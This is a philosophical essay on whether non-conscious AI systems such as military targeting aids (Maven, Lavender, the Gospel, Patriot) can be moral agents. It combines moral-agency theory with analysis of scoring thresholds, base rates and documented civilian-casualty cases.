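# Moral agency without a mind: whether non-conscious decision systems can be moral agents

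## What it means to call a machine a moral agent

A moral agent is an entity that can act rightly or wrongly, and whose actions others can judge as its own. The usual example is an adult human. Brey (2014) describes a traditional usage in which the term covers only humans, because they know right from wrong and can choose freely based on their considered moral judgments. Nailer (2022) notes in *Moral Agency* that a vast literature examines when it is appropriate to hold individuals responsible, but far less of it examines which kinds of individual merit being held responsible at all.

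Software has made this question practical. A targeting aid is a program that finds, ranks or recommends military targets while a person formally decides whether to strike. Nothing suggests that such a program is aware of anything, yet its output can help determine who dies. Suppose it recommends a house, an officer approves the strike, and the people inside turn out to be a family with no part in the war. The outcome is terrible, but whether the program has done wrong depends heavily on what one means by an agent.

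Writers who call a machine or program an "artificial moral agent" mean very different things by it. Müller (2021), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that several authors borrow "agent" from software engineering, where the word implies nothing about rights or responsibilities. Philosophers who mean more than this disagree about what a moral agent is. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, collects definitions of a moral agent as an entity that must meet the demands of morality, one that can act competently in moral matters, or one that is open to praise and blame, and observes that it seems possible to have some of these features without others. Semler defines a moral agent as "a genuine source of moral action", which roughly means an entity that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does.

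### Four questions that the word "agent" runs together

It helps to ask separately whether a machine affects people for good or ill, whether it acts, whether it can itself do wrong, and whether it can deserve blame. Five familiar cases show how the answers can differ.

| | Affects people | Acts | Can do wrong as its own act | Can deserve blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | Yes | No | No | No |
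| Dog | Yes | Yes | Usually no, but disputed | Usually no, but disputed |
| Toddler | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Company | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless she has an excuse |

A hurricane has only moral impact, meaning that it brings about good or harm. It can flatten a town, but it doesn't act in the way a burglar does. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, distinguishes what an agent does from what merely happens, and counts even a spider walking across a table as acting. Misselhorn's minimal condition for action is interactivity, which means that the thing and its surroundings act on each other. A hurricane arguably meets that condition too, since it draws heat from the sea and leaves the water cooler. So Misselhorn also requires some intelligence and some autonomy, which for a machine means running without direct human control.

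A stricter test counts something as an action only if it is done for a reason. On the standard account, which goes back to David Hume, a reason combines a belief with a desire or a similar attitude. Someone goes to the library, for example, because she wants to read *Anna Karenina* and believes that the library has it. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can have beliefs or desires. On a view often ascribed to Daniel Dennett, a machine has them if treating it as though it did helps people predict its behavior. On this view, a chess computer has a reason for its moves if the easiest way to predict them is to suppose that it wants to win, whatever happens inside it. Others hold that beliefs and desires must be real inner states. Even whether a targeting aid acts therefore depends on which view of belief and desire one accepts.

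A dog acts, and it is a moral patient, meaning that others can wrong it. Müller notes that simple animals that feel pain but cannot make justified choices are patients without being agents, whereas philosophers normally take every agent to be a patient as well. A machine that was an agent but felt nothing might be an exception. It is less clear whether a dog can itself do right or wrong. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, holds that a good guide dog is itself praiseworthy, and entertains the more contentious idea that it also has "some meagre moral responsibilities".

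A toddler who pushes her brother down the stairs also acts, perhaps with a clear purpose, and may seriously harm him. Semler classes toddlers as agents but not as moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. Having such concepts plausibly requires at least the ability to distinguish a moral norm, such as the rule against hurting people, from a convention, such as the rule against eating with one's fingers.

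Companies are a harder case because they have no feelings of their own, yet theories of group agency often treat them as moral agents. Semler mentions the reply that companies contain conscious people, which makes them a poor precedent for a machine that contains none. Companies are also *legal persons*, which adds to the confusion because the term means only that they can hold legal rights and duties. Müller reports that in 2016 the European Parliament considered giving robots this kind of status to deal with civil liability. Such a status could settle who pays for damage without settling whether a robot can do wrong.

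Even an adult can act wrongly without deserving blame. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the vial has done the wrong thing, and it was her act, but she does not deserve blame. Moral responsibility for an action, in the sense of being a fitting target of praise or blame for it, requires more than having performed it.

### Persons, consciousness and the full AI mind

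Philosophers usually explain the adult's position by calling her a person. In Müller's account, personhood makes an entity a responsible agent with duties, and it is traditionally linked to free will and consciousness. Sullins grants that the robots of his day are not persons but argues that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person.

"Consciousness" also has two relevant meanings. *Phenomenal consciousness* means that there is something it is like to be in a state, such as feeling pain. *Access consciousness* means that information is available to a system for reasoning, memory and control, whether or not the system feels anything. Semler illustrates the difference with the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that works exactly as a human does but has no experiences. It may scream and pull its hand away from a hot stove, but it feels no pain. Semler considers access consciousness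 plainly necessary for moral agency, so the dispute over machines is mostly about phenomenal consciousness.

A *full AI mind* is a hypothetical artificial system with consciousness, self-awareness and understanding like a human adult's. Great capability would not prove that a system is one. Müller similarly distinguishes general-purpose AI from what the philosopher John Searle called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. A program might handle any office task people gave it without settling whether that claim is true. A targeting aid makes a good test case because nobody mistakes it for a full AI mind.

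### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

In 2006, James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, proposed an influential four-level classification that uses the word "agent" broadly.

The lowest category is the *ethical impact agent*, which is anything whose operation has ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a 2009 restatement, is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. The same device can do good and later do harm. Moor imagines a program that compares dates but stores only the last two digits of the year. It works well for its users until 2000 and misleads them afterwards.

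An *implicit ethical agent* is a machine whose makers have built ethical considerations, typically safety or security, into the way it works. One example is the cockpit device that warns pilots when the ground is near. It has what Moor calls a designed reflex, and does not reason about the value of the passengers' lives. Moor describes this kind of design as a built-in virtue, and says that a computer has a built-in vice when a virus has made it send spam.

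The *explicit ethical agent* is the first kind that reasons about ethics. It can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor's example is the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which must avoid harming humans, obey orders and protect themselves, in that order of priority. Moor does not recommend these laws. A robot with a strict duty to prevent harm might roam the world looking for people to rescue, or interfere with its owner's plans because they carried some risk. An explicit ethical agent would act *from* ethics and not merely in line with it. Two years earlier, in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) had used a slightly less demanding definition. There, an explicit agent has general principles or at least acts as if it had them, and in some cases it may differ from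 an implicit agent only in degree.

A *full ethical agent*, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (states, such as beliefs, that are about something). Moor did not expect robots to reach this level in the foreseeable future, if ever, and advised researchers to aim for explicit agents. He was content to hold machines below this level causally responsible, which in practice meant repairing or reprogramming them when they malfunctioned.

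On this scheme, a targeting aid is at least an ethical impact agent. If its makers have programmed it never to propose a hospital as a target, it is also an implicit ethical agent in that respect. It might also lower a target's rank as estimated civilian deaths rise. This somewhat resembles both weighing a moral consideration and a thermostat responding to heat, and Moor's remark about degree allows both descriptions.

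Misselhorn doubts that the two lower kinds are agents at all. The moral quality of the watch lies in how people use it, and that of the cockpit alarm comes entirely from its designers. Even a hammer would arguably count as an ethical impact agent, since it can drive a nail or break a skull. The doubt seems right, and it matters for reading the literature, because calling a device an ethical agent in Moor's lowest sense means only that it has moral impact. Serious disputes about action and wrongdoing begin with the explicit agent.

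In *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether Moor's typology is still useful to lawmakers now that the European Union regulates AI by level of risk. Czyszczoń proposes keeping Moor's four kinds of agent and adding ratings for complexity, autonomy and behavioural predictability. Each rating corresponds to duties in the EU's AI Act: complexity to risk management, autonomy to human oversight, and predictability to interpretability and traceability. Czyszczoń classes most current applications, including self-driving cars and content filters, as implicit agents, and regards explicit agents as largely a research programme with a few prototypes. The proposal is purely conceptual, and Czyszczoń acknowledges that the thresholds for autonomy and unpredictability still need empirical work. It could help a regulator decide where to demand more supervision, but it does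 less to settle whether a machine can do wrong, because it treats agency as a role that emerges between people and systems instead of a property that the machine has or lacks.

### User, tool and victim

People can already make sense of harm involving machines with what Sullins calls the standard user, tool and victim model. Someone uses a tool, the tool harms someone else, and people blame the user. The model also covers complex machines such as remotely controlled drones. The operator may be far from the victim, but humans take part in all the major decisions, so Sullins assigns praise and blame to the people who design, program and operate the drone.

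A machine is harder to regard as only a tool when it chooses among actions. Sullins compares such machines to guide dogs, which he counts as a technology because humans have bred and trained them for their purposes. People praise the dog as well as its trainer, but they would not praise a white cane. He calls robots autonomous if they make at least some of the major decisions about their actions using their own programming. In 2006 he thought that none came near a dog's mental abilities, but that some already had more in common with a guide dog than with a hammer. Their programmers are partly responsible for what the robots do, much as parents are one of several influences on a person's moral choices.

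Misselhorn makes a similar case with AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat some of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its programmers supplied the algorithms it used to choose moves, but they could not anticipate every move. Since humans neither predicted nor controlled its moves, Misselhorn thinks it makes sense to call such a system an artificial agent.

Unpredictability is weak support for that conclusion, since hurricanes are also hard to predict and impossible to control. Selmer Bringsjord has pressed a related objection using a laboratory robot named PERI, which Sullins describes. PERI's program determines whether it holds a globe, which represents a good act, or drops it, which represents a bad one. A random element would let PERI surprise its programmers, but a random outcome is no more the robot's free choice than a programmed one. Sullins replies that culture,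 education and brain chemistry shape people's choices too, so requiring a will free of such causes would disqualify everyone. His reply weakens the objection but doesn't show that PERI is an agent. AlphaGo does show, more narrowly, that designers can understand how a system works without having chosen the particular thing it does, which is still awkward for the ordinary model.

The targeting aid raises a further difficulty because it does not fire; it selects a target, which the officer then approves. The ordinary model focuses on the officer as the user, but part of the choice may have been made earlier, in a ranking that no person steered towards that particular house. An autonomous weapon removes even the approval, since once activated it selects and attacks targets without further human decision.

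Philosophers have taken three main positions on whether non-conscious systems can be moral agents. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, writing in 2004, relax the criteria so that a mindless system can qualify at a suitable level of abstraction, meaning the set of observable features chosen to describe it. Semler keeps strict criteria, such as responsiveness to moral reasons, but denies that phenomenal consciousness is one of them. Brey does not accept machines as moral agents, but counts them as "moral factors" when they influence moral outcomes.

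## How a targeting aid turns data into a recommendation to strike

Militaries use the term *kill chain* for the steps from detecting an enemy target to checking what the attack achieved. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* attributes Ukraine's heavy investment in AI to the need to complete these steps quickly.

A targeting aid covers the middle of the chain. It takes in data, classifies what the data describe, scores each candidate and lists those above a cut-off, and people choose from the list what to strike. Much about real systems is secret, so this section follows an invented case and adds what is public about real systems. The case is the house from the earlier example, where a strike kills a family with no part in the war. The program recommended the house because of a mobile phone. A fighter used the phone until last spring, when he sold it to a schoolteacher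 who lives in the house with her children.

### From data to score

The US military's main targeting aid is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, according to company demonstrations cited in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

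A search for people relies more on phones, contacts and addresses. In an analysis of four digital tools that Israel's military uses in Gaza, Human Rights Watch (2024) warns that a phone is a poor stand-in for a person, because people in a war zone often change numbers or devices. In the invented case, the data show a phone that was previously used to call other fighters and is now at a certain address at night. It is still linked to the fighter's name because nobody has corrected an old entry. Later calculations can reveal the sale only if it left some trace in the data.

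The next step is classification, in which a program called a classifier sorts things into categories using patterns found in earlier examples. Engineers trained Maven's image classifiers on millions of labelled pictures. The software draws yellow outlines around possible targets and blue ones around friendly forces and no-strike zones.

A targeting aid can classify an object correctly and still contribute to killing civilians. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on a book by Katrina Manson, reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. According to Barakat, the survivor, the people inside were farm labourers going home from an olive press. His two friends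 died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, as it was built to do, but its label contained nothing about who was inside or where they were going, and it was people who judged the vehicle to be a threat.

Membership of an armed group is harder to classify because it isn't visible in images. Human Rights Watch describes a method called positive-unlabelled learning, which it believes Israel's military uses. Engineers combine the records of people the military already suspects of belonging to a militant group with those of a much larger population whose status is unknown. The algorithm looks for features that the suspects share, then searches for the same features in everyone else. Being in a chat group with a suspected militant might raise a person's score.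 Repeatedly changing phones or addresses might also raise it, although families who flee bombing change addresses repeatedly too. The method's errors are hard to count because the engineers have no verified list of non-fighters to test it against.

The targeting aid gives each person a score, say 83 out of 100 for the supposed owner of the teacher's phone. This score can be read as an 83% chance that the person is a fighter only if someone has checked that about 83 of every 100 people with that score are fighters. Even then, the percentage describes a group of people with similar records. The teacher either is or isn't a fighter, and anyone who knew her could say which.

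A classifier like this computes how closely a record resembles the records of known suspects. Nothing in it represents the teacher's death, the program itself, or the program's part in the strike. Some military software does estimate how many civilians an attack would affect. According to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the NZ Herald, Israeli software combines drone footage with smartphone signals to count the people in an area. An officer may read the resulting "4" as four people who could die, but the program would process a count of parked cars in the same way.

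### Why the cut-off is a moral choice

Someone has to decide how high a score must be before a person goes on the list. That decision has larger consequences than it may seem, because most people in any population are not combatants.

In a hypothetical territory with 1,000,000 adults, 20,000 are combatants. A classifier correctly flags 90% of the combatants (18,000 people) and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980,000 adults (49,000 people). The resulting list has 67,000 names, and only 27% of them belong to combatants, even though the classifier is right about at least 90% of each group.

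The reason is the *base rate*, the share of combatants in the population before anyone runs the program. Here it is 2%, so there are 49 other adults for every combatant. The program is 18 times as likely to flag a combatant as to flag someone else (90% against 5%), but that is not enough to make up for odds of 49 to 1. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the share of combatants that the program flags and *f* the share of other people that it flags, then

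share of the list who are combatants = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

A classifier that wrongly flagged only 1% of non-combatants would do much better, producing a list of 27,800 people, of whom 18,000, or 65%, would be combatants. For combatants to make up 90% of the list, it could flag only about 0.2% of non-combatants.

Engineers can sometimes reduce false alarms by building a better classifier. An officer with a given classifier can only move the cut-off, and a higher cut-off lets more combatants escape the list as well. Suppose the first classifier gives these results at two settings:

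| Cut-off | Combatants on the list | Others on the list | Share who are combatants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| High | 12,000 | 1,960 | 86% |

Moving from the high setting to the low one adds 6,000 combatants and 47,040 other people, or almost eight others for each extra combatant. The arithmetic produces both rows of the table but doesn't determine which setting to use. Sylvia (2025) makes the same point about real campaigns, arguing that even with good software, a low threshold for identifying targets could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

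A cut-off implies a moral view about how to weigh the two possible errors. Assume that the scores are true probabilities, and that a commander thinks wrongly listing one civilian is *k* times as bad as missing one combatant. If a person has probability *p* of being a combatant, the expected harm is *k*(1 − *p*) from listing him and *p* from leaving him off. Listing him is less harmful only if *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). The cut-off should therefore be 50% for a commander who thinks the two errors equally bad, 90% for one who thinks listing a civilian is nine times as bad, and 99% for one who thinks it is 99 times as bad.

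Many people would refuse to trade civilians against combatants at any fixed rate. They might hold that nobody may attack a person without specific evidence about that person, however high the score. Human Rights Watch notes that the laws of war presume people to be civilians, whereas a suspicion score can create the opposite presumption. Requiring specific evidence is also a moral position about when a score justifies an attack. Engineers could write any of these positions into the software as a rule, but a person would still have chosen it.

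### The list, the officer and the strike

The software then ranks the people or places above the cut-off. When there are more targets than bombs, whether the teacher's house is fifth or five-hundredth may decide whether anyone attacks it that day. Maven can also propose which aircraft or other weapon to assign to each target.

These steps often involve several programs. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, explains in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that militaries chain together algorithms whose flaws feed into one another. Suppose one program identifies the right person and another finds the right house, each 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be right only 81% of the time. The officer may see a single entry on a screen, with nothing to show that it depends on two uncertain steps.

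The officer knows the teacher only through the same record, but unlike the program, he can wonder whether someone else now has the phone, ask someone to watch the house or refuse to approve the strike. Whether he does depends on how much time he has and on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checks.

If he approves the strike, the bomb hits the house and the software may record a target as destroyed. That entry would be accurate but incomplete. Someone has to inspect the site or talk to the neighbours before the record can show that a teacher and her children were in the house.

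### Aids, supervised weapons and autonomous weapons

Unlike a weapon that acts by itself, a targeting aid needs a person's approval for a strike, so nothing happens if the operator faints. A *supervised weapon* would still attack, because its operator's role is to watch and to stop it when necessary. An autonomous weapon without such supervision can attack with nobody watching. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, updated in 2023, treats supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon.

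The Patriot air-defence system can fire automatically while its crew supervises, or it can work like a targeting aid and wait for the crew's order. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both men on board. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry, whose findings were published in 2004, found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and that the jet's identification equipment had not answered the battery's signal. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. A person made the final decision, but the crew had little to go on besides the system's classification.

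The British inquiry also criticised the criteria that the system used to recognise these missiles. The system's makers had chosen a cut-off broad enough to cover many missiles from around the world, long before the crew saw anything on their screen. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq actually had.

In April 2003 another Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the military had trained crews to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during a period in which Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. Because friendly flights so outnumbered missiles, mistaking only one flight in 4,000 for a missile would have produced about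 as many false alarms as there were real missiles to engage.

### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Official inquiries established the main facts about the Patriot cases. The evidence about Israel's targeting aids comes mostly from anonymous testimony, which the Israeli military disputes, and from the military's own statements.

Both sides agree that two tools exist. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other physical objects as possible targets, while Lavender deals with people. The Israel Defense Forces describe both as aids for intelligence analysts in an account last updated in October 2026 (IDF, 2024). According to this account, the Gospel combines large datasets to suggest objects that an analyst might investigate. The analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether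 to strike.

The Gospel has greatly increased the supply of targets. The Washington Post quotes Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military, as saying that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the Gospel generated 100 a day. According to the newspaper, the military announced in November 2023 that the system had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. These figures come from the military and its former head, who had reason to promote the Gospel. They show that the system was important, but not how many of its suggestions analysts rejected.

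*Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the military aims for a "complete match" between the Gospel's recommendation and a human analyst's before a strike. A match gives the commander much less assurance if the analyst starts from the Gospel's recommendation and looks for support than if she reaches her own conclusion before seeing it. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) asked military lawyers about the system, and they replied in February 2024 that its use met all of Israel's legal obligations. ACRI found the answer unsatisfactory and wrote again that April.

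The more serious dispute concerns Lavender. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation, which AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces. It rests on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand involvement with AI targeting. None gave their names. Their account differs from the military's on almost every important point:

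| | The military's account | The officers' account |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A database that organises existing intelligence and is not a list of people approved for attack | A program that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and at its peak marked 37,000 people |
| Human checks | An analyst independently examines every target | For junior militants early in the war, sometimes only a check that the target was male, which one officer said took about 20 seconds |
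| Civilian deaths | Commanders weigh the expected harm of each strike individually | For a time, a fixed allowance of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant |

The IDF told the Guardian, which had early access to the officers' testimony, that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

That denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture given in 2023, before the war, by the officer who headed AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool that looked for new suspects who resembled known ones, and said that the military had first used it in 2021. According to +972, he also said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He added that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch studied the presentation and believes that the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. There is therefore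 good evidence that the Israeli military has used a program that scores people. It is less certain that this program was Lavender, and the accounts of how officers used it in late 2023 remain allegations.

The Washington Post investigation partly corroborates +972's account. Three people told the newspaper that Lavender scores people by their likelihood of belonging to a militant group. Two said the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained troops had sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction. Another person said that at times the only confirmation required was that the target was male. The newspaper also reports that vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours, which suggests that practice varied between units or over time. Because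 the sources are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell whether some of them also spoke to +972.

The officers also said that the military approved Lavender's sweeping use about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and reportedly found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. That 90% is an estimate of how much of the list was correct. In the invented example, the program caught 90% of all combatants, but only 27% of the people on its list were combatants. If the reported figure is accurate, Lavender's list was much more reliable than that, but a 10% error rate among 37,000 people would still mean 3,700 people wrongly marked.

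The true error rate could have been higher. The sample covered only the list at the cut-off then in use, and a senior officer said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". A lower threshold would normally add more people who merely resembled militants. Another source said that the engineers had used "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers in the training data. If the people who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they could have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. The officers also described errors like the case of the teacher's phone, such as when a militant gave his phone to his son or brother.

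The approval step may also have worked less well than the military's rules suggest. The Washington Post reports that senior commanders received recommendations without being told whether a person or an algorithm had produced them. A commander who doesn't know that a program is involved can hardly allow for its weaknesses. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers of targets, as well as automation bias, may be among the reasons for hurried reviews.

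### Maven and language models in 2026

The largest known use of a targeting aid in 2026 has been in the US war against Iran, which began on 28 February. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage, and it has since become a general system for planning and directing attacks. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports public statements that two senior Pentagon officials made in September. James Mazol said that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's head of AI, said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

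"Helped" might mean that Maven proposed a target, or only that it displayed a map or assigned an aircraft to a target that people had found. Stanley's figure comes to about 340 targets a day, which fits an independent estimate of 300 to 500 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cited in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

Other figures describe the system's capacity. The head of the US satellite intelligence agency said in March that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* gives a similar goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, and reports that in military exercises 20 soldiers handled a workload that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. At full speed, Maven could produce 24,000 recommendations a day, about 70 times the number of targets that the US military actually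 struck, so these figures don't mean that an officer approved a strike in Iran every few seconds. The concern is how long officers spent on each target they approved, which the Pentagon has not disclosed.

Maven is also replacing the tools that an officer might once have used to check its recommendations against. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports the Pentagon AI chief's statement that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems. A single system is more convenient and may prevent people from missing information. But an officer who checks a recommendation in the system that produced it may be looking at the same outdated entry that the recommendation was based on.

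Maven now includes a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Newsmax reported in April that Anthropic's model Claude let users question Maven in ordinary language. It also reported that the arrangement was ending because Anthropic refused to let the model be used for fully automated strikes or for tracking US citizens. The Pentagon was considering models from Google, OpenAI and xAI as replacements.

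Accounts of Claude's role in targeting differ. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of reporting by the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, says that Claude generated target recommendations, supplied coordinates and set priorities. The US military has confirmed less. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'*, a US Central Command spokesman said only that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". The evidence that Claude was used in Maven is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it chose or ranked targets.

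A language model makes it harder to say what the software represents. A simple classifier has no quantity that stands for death or for itself, but a language model can write a paragraph about the children in the teacher's house, or about its own part in recommending the strike. The ability to write such sentences does not settle whether the model understands them. A language model may also make the cut-off harder to find. When a classifier gives a score, an officer can ask who set the threshold at 80. If a language model writes that a house is a "high-priority target", the balance between missing a fighter and killing a family may depend on the model's training and instructions, and no single number records it.

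The worst reported civilian incident of the war seems to have begun with old data. According to Money.bg, a preliminary Pentagon investigation found that a US Tomahawk missile had probably hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The attack killed more than 165 people, most of them girls between 7 and 12. People familiar with the findings said the military had used outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Satellite images show that the school was separated from a neighbouring military site in about 2017. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But these reports do not establish that Maven or any language model selected the school, and an analyst using outdated coordinates could have made the same mistake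 without AI.

Little public evidence shows whether targeting aids reduce or increase civilian deaths overall. The Israeli military told the Washington Post that its tools had reduced harm to civilians and made targeting more accurate. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had done either. The Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes the software assisted, so a rise in deaths after its introduction cannot show that the software caused it. People could also have caused the rise by intensifying the fighting, loosening the rules or permitting more targets.

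## Defining moral agency by what a system does

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, a position they call "mind-less morality". If they are right, the targeting aid may have done wrong even though it has no idea what it is doing, which many people would deny. Sullins accepts much of their argument but adds requirements, including behaviour that looks intentional. On both accounts, an observer can tell whether a system is a moral agent by watching what it does.

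Philosophers traditionally distinguish moral evil, which people cause, from natural evil, such as earthquakes and disease. In *Artificial Evil* (2001), the philosopher Floridi and the computer scientist Sanders, who worked together at Oxford, argued that autonomous software had produced a new class of hybrid harms that fit neither category well.

They also doubted that anyone could always trace such harm to particular people. Teams write software, managers decide what goes into it, and much of it is made of purchased parts of uncertain origin. In *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, Floridi (2014) restates the 2004 argument and calls it outdated to think that some human must always be accountable for what software does.

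### Levels of abstraction

People describing the same thing often mention different features of it. In an example from the paper, an eavesdropper hears three people discussing an object. A collector says it has had only one owner, a hobby mechanic says its engine is not the original, and an economist says its spare parts are expensive. The object is probably a car, and each speaker has described it at a different level of abstraction.

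An *observable* is a variable with a specified kind of value, together with a statement of which feature of the system it stands for. A *level of abstraction* is a finite, non-empty set of observables. The teacher's house, for instance, can be described at several levels. The officer sees an address, a score and a rank, an engineer sees a phone record and the calculation that turned it into a score, and a neighbour sees a woman and three children. Each description can be accurate, but only the neighbour's shows that no fighter lives there.

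Floridi and Sanders argue that we cannot say whether something is an agent until we specify a level of abstraction. They cite Alan Turing as a precedent. In 1950 Turing proposed a test for intelligence instead of defining it. He set the test at a fixed level, a typed conversation in which the judge sees only text. Letting the judge also look behind the screen would change the level and make it a different test.

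At a given level, a system's *state* is the set of values its observables have at one moment. *Transition rules* determine how the system moves from one state to the next. For example, a thermostat might move from "heater off" to "heater on" under the rule that the heater runs below 19 degrees.

### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

At a very abstract level, an agent is anything that affects its surroundings, so a person and an earthquake are agents in the same sense. Floridi and Sanders therefore choose a less abstract level, which adds three criteria.

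| Criterion | Definition | What would meet it in a targeting aid |
|---|---|---|
| Interactivity | The agent and its environment can act on each other | It takes in phone records and sends a list to officers |
| Autonomy | The agent can change its state without directly responding to an interaction | It re-ranks the list overnight although no new data have arrived |
| Adaptability | Interactions can change the transition rules by which the agent changes state | After officers reject several houses, it scores similar houses differently |

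Autonomy in this sense is much weaker than the self-government that moral philosophers usually mean by the word. Even a clock has it, since its hands move without anyone touching them. Adaptability excludes far more systems, and of the criteria it depends most on the chosen level.

Their main illustration is Menace, a machine that the computer scientist Donald Michie built out of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it might face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads it played. After a draw, he adds another bead of the colour he drew to each box he used, and after a win he adds three. Bad moves gradually disappear from the boxes, until Menace never loses.

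Someone who watches a single game cannot see any learning, so Menace is not adaptive at that level. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve. Its rule for choosing moves seems to change, so it qualifies as an agent. But someone who can also look inside the boxes finds that the rule has always been to draw a bead at random from the right box. Only the number of beads has changed, so at this level Menace is not an agent.

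Floridi and Sanders think modern software usually resembles the tournament, because its makers prevent users from reading the code. A spam filter that learns which messages its user wants is an agent at the user's level, although it may not be one at the programmer's.

### Whether a frozen system can adapt

Engineers often train a classifier and then freeze it, keeping its numerical settings fixed while people use it. A military has good reason to want this, since a program that kept changing would no longer be the one it had tested. A frozen classifier gives the same record the same score every time, so to someone who can see both the record and the score, it is interactive but not adaptive. If it computes only when someone gives it a record, it isn't autonomous either. Floridi and Sanders reach the same conclusion about a hospital thermostat that merely responds to the room temperature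 and data about the patients.

An observer who watched for longer might find adaptation. If the makers retrain the classifier every month, its rules change between versions, partly because of what happened in the field. But people do the retraining, so the adapting system is the company together with its software. That combination may be the more plausible agent. Floridi and Sanders count organisations as agents because they deal with others, make internal changes and revise their strategies.

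Stored data make the question harder. Suppose the classifier is frozen, but the aid also keeps a file of houses that officers have rejected and ranks similar ones lower. An officer who cannot see the file will think the aid is learning, while an engineer will see a fixed rule that uses a growing file, much as Menace's operator uses the boxes. Language models raise the same difficulty, because their settings usually stay fixed during a conversation but their answers depend on what the user has already written.

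The definition does not settle these cases. Floridi and Sanders remark that if a system's transition rules are part of its visible state, adaptability may follow from the other two criteria. Yet they conclude that Menace is not adaptive once its boxes are open, even though its beads are then part of its visible state. By the reasoning they apply to Menace, a frozen aid is not adaptive, but neither is almost any learning program when its designers look at it. By their earlier remark, even a frozen aid might be adaptive, provided that it stores something that later alters its output.

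It is also unclear why adaptability should matter so much morally. Two aids could recommend striking the teacher's house based on the same record, yet only the one that could learn from the strike afterwards would be a candidate for moral agency. Engineers can correct frozen software too, which weakens the argument that adaptability matters because only an adaptive system can respond to correction.

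### From agent to moral agent

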